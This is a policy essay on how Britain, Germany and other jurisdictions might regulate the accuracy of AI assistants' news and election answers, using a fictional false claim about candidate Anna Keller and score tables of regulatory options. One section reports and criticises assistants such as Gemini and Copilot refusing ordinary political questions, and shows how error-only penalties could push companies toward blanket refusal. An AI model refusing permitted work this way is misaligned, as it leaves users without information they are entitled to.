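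Moriarty (2026) argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the FTC's proposed policy statement threatens speech less than its language suggests. On his reading, the FTC could sue a company over a false claim about how it had designed its model, but not over a left-wing answer. However, the FTC also infers a promise of neutrality from the nature of the product, so a company that had promised nothing might still need a prominent disclaimer. The think tank FDD is more sympathetic to federal action, and argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue. Comments on the proposed statement closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

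In February 2024 a user on X posted screenshots in which Gemini, asked whether Narendra Modi was a fascist, replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist" (Outlook India's *Govt Likely To Issue Notice To Google Over AI Platform's Malicious Response*). Gemini had given no clear answer to the same question about Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Within days, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology, said that the answer about Modi directly violated the country's IT rules and several provisions of the criminal code, according to Udayavani's *Is Modi fascist?* (2024).

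On 1 March, shortly before a general election, his ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and to warn users that answers might be wrong (Internet Governance Project, *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory*, 2024). Every language model makes mistakes, so the ministry could have called any of them unreliable. It soon withdrew the advisory (Nachiappan, *India's Nimble AI Approach*, 2024), and a revised version dropped the permission requirement.

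The user who posted the screenshots reasonably complained about uneven treatment. An independent tester could have checked the complaint by asking Gemini the same question about 50 leaders. Chandrasekhar had a conflict of interest in judging it because he belonged to Modi's government and party. The Wire quoted a similar concern about his control over website blocking, and asked whether an autonomous body outside the ministry should hold such powers.

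None of these officials worked for an accuracy regulator. They used consumer law, public contracts and general internet rules, so declining to create such a regulator doesn't protect assistants from political pressure. A law with narrow limits could help companies resist, because they could point to what officials may not ask for. But all these officials complained about answers that embarrassed their own side, and they would have liked a regulator's powers.

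### When assistants refuse political questions

Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict what its chatbot said about elections. It applied the restrictions in India in March 2024, less than three weeks after the row over Modi. The row can't fully explain the restrictions, because Google had announced them before it happened, but it is unlikely to have made Google less cautious. TechCrunch found in March 2025 that Gemini was still refusing some basic questions about American politicians.

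Refusals can be uneven too. In 2024 the research group AI Forensics found that Copilot blocked election questions much more consistently in English than in several other European languages. By mid-2025 assistants rarely refused ordinary news questions, presumably because companies had decided that an unhelpful assistant loses users. The EBU study recorded 17 refusals across more than 3,100 questions.

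A badly designed penalty could reverse that. Suppose an answer is worth 1p to a company and each error costs it 10p in penalties. Refusing is then the better choice whenever the chance of error is above 10%. At the error rates Forum AI found for evergreen prompts and breaking news, 26% and 44%, a company would stop answering both. If each unjustified refusal cost 4p, the company would refuse only when the chance of error was above 50%. (The sums are invented, but any penalty for errors alone has this effect.)

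An assistant serves its users well when it declines to name the winner while officials are still counting votes and links to the electoral authority. But refusing to list the candidates is a disservice to users, and it probably hurts the candidates they haven't already heard of most.

### Why an assistant is not a newspaper

The comparison with newspapers is the best argument against a regulator, but an assistant's answer has no editor and usually only one reader. A newspaper's editor chooses to publish a story and can defend it, and rivals can read the story and attack it. ICLE argues that competition punishes inaccurate chatbots, and notes that Google quickly changed its product after public criticism of ideologically charged errors. People could share and mock those errors, but a wrong date in a private conversation about council elections doesn't draw the same public criticism.

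AI assistants also misreport news organisations' work while naming them as the source. When Perplexity altered quotes in an answer based on BBC reporting, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the BBC had got the quotes wrong. BBC research published with the EBU study found that people who notice errors in AI summaries blame news organisations as well as AI companies. Requiring Perplexity to correct the quotes would not restrict what the BBC could publish.

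European law already has a similar remedy, the right of reply, which lets a person respond in the same newspaper or programme that made a false claim about them. The European Court of Human Rights regards this as a normal part of media law. The US Supreme Court struck down a right of reply for newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) because it interfered with editors' decisions about what to print. A publisher's right to have an AI system's misquotation corrected would be more modest than either right of reply, since a judge would only need to compare the system's answer with the article.

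The EBU and WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, run a joint campaign asking AI companies to be accurate, attribute news clearly, draw on a wide range of sources and get publishers' consent before using news content. Publishers are much less keen on state involvement in their own work. British newspapers campaigned for years against the legal costs rule in section 40. Robert Colvile, a newspaper columnist who runs a think tank, called the rule "pretty chilling" in evidence published in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The future of news* (2024). He wanted a higher bar for government intervention in news than in almost any other industry.

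The free-expression groups agree that officials should not rule on political truth, but they differ on what else the law may do. FIRE, an American free speech group, criticised the *Garcia* ruling for breaking with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The ACLU (2026) distinguishes uses of AI that are protected speech or editorial activity from uses that are not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accepts that the law can regulate chatbots if the rules are tailored to the harm. In 2017 the free-expression monitors of the United Nations and three regional organisations declared that general bans on "false news" are incompatible with international standards. A duty to test for wrong polling dates is much narrower than a general ban, but each extension of the duty to a new political subject would bring it closer to one.

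### How far the safeguards work

A process duty prevents the most obvious abuse, because the regulator never orders a company to change an individual answer. But the regulator could still apply informal pressure. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable. The lists had no legal force, but distributors withdrew the books, and in 1963 the Supreme Court held that the commission's practice was unconstitutional censorship. If a regulator's staff mentioned in a meeting that an assistant seemed harsh on the health minister, the company might likewise soften the assistant's answers.

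Attribution rules let officials avoid most political questions. Harder cases remain, such as whether a paraphrase of a politician's speech is fair. An attribution rule also does not apply when an assistant answers from its training data and names no source. Answers about voting procedure therefore need a factual rule as well, with the official election timetable as the reference.

Independent appointments and funding make it harder for ministers to put allies in charge or cut a regulator's budget after an unwelcome finding, but written guarantees don't always hold. American law allows no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners from one party, but Trump dismissed both Democrats in March 2025. The FTC approved its AI proposal by two votes to none, and its chairman said the final policy would advance the president's goals (FTC (2026)). In Britain, ministers replaced the chair of the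 CMA in January 2025 because they wanted it to do more for economic growth.

Germany has a stricter model. Its constitutional court ruled in 2014 that politicians and officials may hold no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of the public broadcaster ZDF, and an independent commission assesses how much money public broadcasters need. An accuracy regulator could have both protections. They would limit ministers' influence, but board members and staff could still share a political outlook.

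Outside auditors keep the people who mark answers separate from those who can impose fines. But choosing the auditor is then political, and one team may have blind spots. A regulator could appoint two teams with different political outlooks and count only the errors that both find. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and each team independently spots 80% of the errors but marks 5% of the correct answers as errors. Each team would report 200 errors, but 40 of those answers would be correct. The teams would agree on about 130, of which only about two would be correct. The regulator would miss more errors, but its findings would be much harder to dismiss as partisan. This works only if the teams don't make the same mistakes, which is why their outlooks should differ.

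Published methods protect against biased selection, which can distort an assistant even if every finding is right. An assistant might make 100 errors about a government, half of them flattering. If ministers complain only about the unflattering ones and the company fixes 40 of those, the assistant becomes more accurate, but 50 of its remaining 60 errors favour the government. A regulator should therefore draw its questions at random from a range of subjects fixed in advance, and give ministers' complaints no priority. It should publish the questions and marks after each round, then use new questions in the next so that companies can't train their models to pass.

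An exemption for publishers' own tools would keep the law from becoming a system for licensing the press. A newspaper's chatbot that answers from the paper's archive is an extension of its journalism, and the paper's existing editorial code can cover it. But if the law exempted any publisher's tools, an AI company could buy a small news site and claim the exemption. The law should instead exempt only tools that answer from material for which the publisher already has editorial responsibility. A newspaper that launched a general assistant searching the whole web would then have the same duties as OpenAI if it had enough users.

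A right of appeal lets a judge overturn a regulator's decision when it has gone too far. In February 2025 the High Court quashed two Ofcom decisions against GB News because Ofcom had applied rules for news programmes to programmes that were not news, but the ruling came 21 months after the earlier programme was broadcast. A company that has quietly changed its answers to please a minister will not appeal, and its users won't know that anything has changed. A law could require ministers and the regulator to publish every request they make to an AI company about its answers on public affairs, and let publishers and civil liberties groups challenge those requests in court.

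## One false answer under each regime, and ways to divide the work

Applying all of these regimes to one fictional wrong answer makes the gaps between them easier to see. On the Monday before a Thursday election in spring 2027, an AI assistant tells some users that a candidate, Anna Keller, has withdrawn. It cites a BBC page with no mention of a withdrawal, and Keller is still standing for election. The assistant is a standalone chatbot that searches the web and has the same legal position as ChatGPT.

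Real assistants have made similar mistakes. The think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. Of the answers, 34.1% contained factual errors, including the wrong date for election day, an invented candidate and a made-up expenses scandal. In a Demos poll, 20% of UK adults said they had used AI to find information about that May's local and devolved elections.

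Keller's case should be easy for a regulator. Candidates in a British parliamentary election can't withdraw after nominations close, weeks before polling day. An official could therefore check the answer against the published list of candidates without taking a political side.

### If the user is in Britain

| Regime | Power over this assistant | Rule broken | Who can complain | What the authority can order | Likely time |
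|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting Code (Ofcom) | No | No | Nobody | Nothing | – |
| Press codes (IPSO, Impress) | Only if the company joins | No | Nobody | Nothing | – |
| Online Safety Act (Ofcom) | Yes, because it searches the web | No, the mistake is lawful | Anyone, but Ofcom does not settle individual complaints | Nothing | – |
| Digital markets rules (CMA) | No, but yes for AI Overviews | No, but possibly for an AI Overview | Publishers | Better attribution systems, from Google only | About six months |
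| Consumer law (CMA) | Yes | Only if the company made misleading claims about its accuracy | Anyone | An end to the claims, and a fine | Many months |
| Data protection (Information Commissioner) | Yes | Probably | Keller | Correction or deletion, and a fine | A month for the company's reply, then much longer |
| Defamation (courts) | Yes | Probably not, since withdrawing is not disreputable | Keller | Damages or an injunction | Months or years |
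| Election law (police and courts) | Yes | No, because nobody knew the statement was false | Anyone | Punishment after a conviction | After the election |
| AI-specific law | None exists | No | Nobody | Nothing | – |

No authority in the table could get the answer corrected before Thursday. Election law comes close to covering it. Section 106(5) of the Representation of the People Act 1983, in *Part II The Election Campaign*, makes it an illegal practice to knowingly publish a false statement that a candidate has withdrawn, in order to help another candidate. The assistant's answer is such a statement, but the assistant's owner did not know it was false and was not trying to help anyone.

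Keller's best claim is under data protection law, because the answer is inaccurate personal data about her. But the company normally has a month to respond to her request. A voter who stayed at home because of the answer can't make the same request, and neither can the BBC, whose name made the answer believable. If the error had appeared in an AI Overview, the BBC could at least have written to the CMA, which invites publishers to comment on Google's changes by email or through a trade association.

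The quickest remedy would be informal. Keller's campaign would contact the company, and an engineer might block the answer the same afternoon. This works best for a candidate from a large party, whose staff know whom to call. An independent standing for the first time might not even hear about the error.

### If the user is in Germany

| Regime | Power over this assistant | Rule broken | Who can complain | What the authority can order | Likely time |
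|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Media Treaty (media authorities) | Probably | No general duty to tell the truth | Anyone | Transparency and fair treatment of journalism | About six months |
| Digital Services Act (European Commission) | Yes | Not by one error, but possibly by inadequate systems | Anyone, through the national coordinator | Changes to systems, and a fine | 18 to 24 months, or less if the company cooperates |
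| Competition law and the DMA (European Commission) | Not without dominance or a designation | No | Competitors and publishers | Nothing | – |
| Consumer law (courts) | Yes | Only if the company made misleading claims about its accuracy | Approved associations and competitors | An end to the claims | About a year |
| GDPR (data protection authorities) | Yes | Probably | Keller | Correction or deletion, and a fine | Possibly years |
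| Personality rights (courts) | Yes | Probably | Keller | A ban on repeating the claim | Days to months |
| AI Act (AI Office) | Yes | No | Anyone | Nothing | – |

A German court is the only authority in either table with a realistic chance of acting before the vote. German law can protect people from false claims about what they have done even if the claims are not insulting, and German judges can grant urgent injunctions within days. But the Munich publishers waited about four months for theirs, so Keller could not count on getting one in time. She would also have to notice the error and pay a lawyer.

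The European Commission has the broadest powers. It could investigate whether the company had tested its assistant's answers about candidates and what it had done about the results. This might protect candidates at the next election, but it would not help Keller.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the assistant gave the same false answer without citing a source, the BBC would have no grounds for complaint, and the CMA could not act even if the answer appeared in an AI Overview, because Google would have credited nobody. The Commission would have less reason to investigate the effect on the media, but as much reason as before to investigate the effect on elections. Keller's rights would not change in either country. A law that dealt only with attribution would therefore give companies a reason to remove their sources. To prevent this, the law would have to require assistants to cite sources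 for news as well as to cite them correctly.

If the assistant answered without searching the web, Ofcom's powers would be in doubt, because its letter on generative AI covers services that search the live internet for their results. A minister cited that letter in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and added that the government would further consider the role of chatbots. Mark Bunting, a senior Ofcom official, has described the approach to chatbots as "case by case" (Figueiredo, 2025, *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*). In the EU, the Commission would have to argue that the chat function is part of the search engine or related to it. If the product could never search the web, neither Ofcom nor the Commission would be likely to have the power to regulate it as a search service. German courts and the data protection authorities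 in both countries would keep their powers.

Now suppose the assistant adds that Keller withdrew after her arrest for fraud. That is defamatory, so the courts become the main authority in Britain too. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act also bans false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct if the speaker's purpose is to affect the result. A judge can then grant a temporary injunction on initial evidence that the statement is false, whereas such injunctions are rare in ordinary libel cases. But an assistant has no such purpose, so Keller would probably have to rely on ordinary libel law. The barristers McCafferty, Zang and Dorfman Mohajer, in *Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983*, ask whether the section is fit for the digital age. It isn't fit for this case. The false claim that Keller has withdrawn misleads voters about their choice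 even without the fraud accusation, but only the accusation gives her a strong case in a British court.

A thousand similar errors about many candidates would make the Commission the main authority in the EU. It could treat them as evidence of a systemic risk to elections and, in an urgent case, order temporary measures. A 2018 French law also requires a judge to rule within 48 hours on false claims that could distort a national election, if their spread is massive and also deliberate, artificial or automated. A thousand private answers might not count as massive, and the procedure was designed for fake accounts, not chatbots.

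In Britain, lawful mistakes remain lawful even when there are a thousand of them. Each candidate could make a data protection request, and the CMA could investigate if the company had advertised its election information as reliable. Ofcom would know about the problem but could not make the company fix it.

### What the regulators' forum can do

Britain's regulators already meet to discuss problems that cross their boundaries. The CMA, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) became a full member in April 2021, according to the FCA. The DRCF says it responds to technologies that "transcend traditional boundaries and remits".

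The forum mostly produces research and advice. Its 2026–27 plan includes a study of consumers' views on the risks of AI, a review of regulatory measures for managing them, and a "Research Lab" to coordinate the members' research (DRCF (2026)). It has also run an AI and Digital Hub, a pilot service for companies developing new products. IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI* quotes a DRCF official as saying that the forum's work on AI agents, which act for users as well as answering them, is in "a listening and learning phase".

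A paper the forum published in March 2026 found that such agents can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at the same time, and can expose gaps that single-sector regulators were not set up to fill (Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*). But the paper does not set policy (PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*), and the forum has no legal powers of its own.

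In Keller's case, the DRCF could help the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom avoid duplicating work. It could also pay for a shared test of election answers, which would be useful. But it could not order the company to do anything or give its members new powers. The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and party finance, isn't a member.

Australia has a similar forum, the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, made up of the competition, media, online safety and privacy regulators. It has published a paper on language models, but it does not change its members' powers. Canada's forum dates from June 2023 and also exists to share information. Its members take turns chairing it for a year, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum*. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by letting a national coordinator formally ask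 the Commission to assess a suspected breach by one of the largest services. The coordinator must give reasons, but the Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so the request could still be unanswered on polling day.

### A new duty for Ofcom

Full Fact (2024) proposed that Ofcom oversee online platforms' and search engines' policies on generative AI. It wanted the next government to amend the Online Safety Act, or pass a new law, to deal better with harmful misinformation. A duty of news accuracy would go somewhat further, because a company with an excellent policy can still produce wrong answers.

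Ofcom's main advantage is that it already has strong legal powers and experience of judging mistakes. It also plans to test whether language models can help it analyse news content at scale, according to RadioToday's *Ofcom to test AI on broadcast news* (2026). That work concerns broadcasting, but a regulator checking thousands of AI answers would need similar tools, and people to check how often the tools were wrong.

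Ofcom's other work would compete with the new duty. Ofcom opened its investigation into X over Grok's sexualised images on 12 January 2026 (Katten, *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms*) and was still issuing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). More dangerous problems would rightly come first, as they would at a specialist AI body, so news accuracy would need its own staff and budget, and a separate fast procedure during elections.

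### A lead regulator that can refer cases

Under another arrangement, one regulator would receive all complaints and test results about AI answers, handle those within its powers and formally refer the rest. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this for news accuracy, though Andrew Breeze's idea that a coordinating AI body should delegate to Ofcom comes close. Full Fact has asked for a transparent system for handling false information incidents during elections, and for stronger investigative powers for the Electoral Commission.

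Parliament would need to name the lead regulator, let the others share evidence with it, and set deadlines for their replies. A reply within two months might be acceptable for an ordinary complaint. In the last week of a campaign, it would have to come within a day.

This would spare people from working out which law applies. Keller could report the answer to Ofcom, which would send the personal data question to the Information Commissioner's Office and warn the Electoral Commission. But a referral is useful only if the authority that receives it can act. If the assistant had told voters that polls closed at 8pm instead of 10pm, no other regulator in Britain would have had the power to order a correction. A referral system therefore needs the new duty as well.

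### A new body

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an independent AI regulator, though it did not propose one specifically for news. Parliament could have such a regulator oversee news accuracy too, or set up a separate body. Either would need a full Act giving it powers over every large assistant, whether or not the assistant searched the web.

When creating a new body, Parliament could limit ministers' role in appointments, have it hire journalists alongside engineers, and give it access to models before release. The new body would not have to fit AI answers into definitions written for search engines.

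A new regulator would also take a long time to set up. The Online Safety Act may not be fully in force until eight years after the 2019 white paper, even though Ofcom already existed. A body that dealt only with accuracy about public affairs would also be an unusually attractive target for a government that disliked its findings. Such a body would have fewer defenders than Ofcom, which can resist some pressure because broadcasters, phone companies and postal users all depend on it for other things.

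### Monitoring without penalties

The EBU and its members want regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). They also consider ongoing independent monitoring of assistants essential. Enforcement could achieve something under the Digital Services Act, but it would achieve little in Britain because most false answers about the news break no law there.

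Monitoring needs no new law, and organisations have already started it. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) is a useful starting point for a common marking scheme. It sorts errors into types such as invented facts, outdated information, mistakes about cause or sequence, and answers that do not match their sources. The false claim about Keller would count as at least an invented fact and a mismatch with the source.

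A monitor could also find the error quickly. Suppose the assistant gives the false answer to 2% of people who ask about Keller. If a monitor asks $n$ times, and each answer is independent, the chance that it sees the error at least once is

$$1-(1-0.02)^n.$$

Asking a question 35 times gives about a 50% chance of catching the error, and asking it 150 times raises that to about 95%. At 150 times per candidate, a by-election with ten candidates would take 1,500 questions per assistant. Software could ask them and check the answers against the official list within hours. The 2024 general election had 4,515 candidates, so the same checks would have taken nearly 680,000 questions per assistant. In a national campaign, a monitor would have to ask each question fewer times and accept that it would miss some errors.

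The monitor can put pressure on companies only through publicity, and they do not always respond to it. Before the US midterms, Microsoft and Meta answered the findings on voting information with general statements, and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, did not reply to NPR, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Two of the seven assistants in that study, Claude and Copilot, produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Publishing such results could at least help users choose a better assistant.

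The choice of monitor also matters. Journalists at the German broadcaster DW found notable flaws in 53% of the answers they marked for the EBU study, and DW's director general, Barbara Massing, used the results to argue for regulation and a fair share of AI revenue for creators. She may be right about both, but a monitor whose employer wants some of that revenue will find it harder to persuade AI companies that its marking is fair. A charity or university with multi-year public funding would be a better choice, provided ministers could not cut the grant after a bad result.

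### Industry codes and what companies promise

In May 2025 broadcasters and publishers proposed five principles for a joint code of practice with technology companies, as WAN-IFRA's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025) reports. Like the later campaign by the EBU and WAN-IFRA, the principles cover permission to use news, attribution and accuracy. The original source would have to be "apparent and accessible" to users, according to The Star's *AI developers should counter misinformation and protect fact-based news* (2025). The principle on permission mainly concerns publishers' commercial interests, but those on attribution and accuracy would apply directly to the false citation in Keller's case.

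AI companies usually answer criticism by pointing to their own improvements and their deals with publishers. After the BBC's first study in February 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT helped users find good journalism through summaries, quotations, links and attribution, and that it had worked with partners to make its citations more accurate. For the 2024 US election, OpenAI sent users who asked how to vote to a website run by state election officials. Perplexity advertised a score of 93.9% for its Deep Research tool on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with stable answers. A high score on that test does not show whether an assistant has kept up with the week's news.

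Some of these measures work. Sending voters to an official website, for example, is cheap and would have prevented many of the errors that American researchers found. But a company can withdraw a voluntary measure at any time, and publisher partnerships give it little reason to fix errors about subjects that no partner covers. In FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, says the AI industry is not making reliable news a priority.

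A regulator could approve a code, audit the companies that sign it and write binding rules if the code fails. The EU has part of this system in its code on disinformation. Australia proposed a fuller version in a 2024 bill, which would have let its media regulator approve industry codes on misinformation and impose its own standards if they proved inadequate. The regulator would not have ruled on most individual posts, and the bill exempted professional news. Opponents still saw it as a threat to free speech, and the government abandoned it in November 2024 because it could not get a majority in the Senate.

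### How the options compare

The scores below are judgements that apply to Britain, on a scale from 0 (poor) to 3 (good). The first four columns cover the tests set out at the start: legal power over the service, a clear standard, a way to measure performance and a remedy.

| Option | Power | Standard | Measurement | Remedy | Independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom with a new duty | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
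| New body | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Lead regulator with referral | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Independent monitoring | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Industry code with a regulator behind it | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Ofcom does better than a new body on the standard, because it has decades of decisions about significant errors to draw on. It does worse on measurement, because it is used to judging individual programmes and has no power over the models. The lead regulator scores poorly on the standard because existing laws leave out most news errors. Giving it a new duty would make this option much the same as the first. Industry codes lose points on independence because the companies would help write the rules and choose how to measure success.

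The gap between the top two is too small to decide between them. The new body gets only 1 for independence because ministers would choose its first board and its whole job would be politically sensitive. If Parliament gave it protections like those of the German broadcaster ZDF, its independence score could rise to 3 and its total to 14. The same protections could also raise Ofcom to 14, so this is a reason to protect whichever body does the work rather than to build a new one. Monitoring gets 3 only if AI companies and publishers don't fund it and ministers cannot cut off its funding.

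The order changes if one aim matters more than the rest:

| What comes first | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Monitoring | Industry code | Referral | Ofcom | New body |
| Press freedom | Monitoring | Referral | Industry code | Ofcom | New body |
| Breadth of coverage | New body | Ofcom | Monitoring | Industry code | Referral |

Monitoring is the fastest option because it can start without Parliament and report within days. The Dutch data protection authority published its warning about voting advice eight days before an election, when a formal investigation would hardly have begun. An industry code could also start without a law, but only once the companies agreed to it.

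Monitoring again ranks first for press freedom because a monitor can't punish anyone. Referral ranks second because it adds no new rule about truth. An industry code is riskier because companies may follow a regulator's hints to avoid binding rules, and nobody outside would know. A duty for Ofcom limited to voting information and attribution would be safer than its fourth place suggests.

A new body is the best choice for breadth, because Parliament could give it power over every large assistant and the models inside them. Ofcom could cover the same assistants but would need help with the models. Monitoring can cover any public assistant and any subject, but it binds nobody. A code binds only the companies that sign it, and referral helps only with errors that existing law covers.

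Parliament could divide the work between an independent monitor and Ofcom. In Keller's case, the monitor could find the false answer on Monday and publish its finding on Tuesday, and the company could correct the answer before the polls opened. If the same fault returned at the next election, Ofcom could use the monitor's records to make the company explain why it had not fixed the cause.
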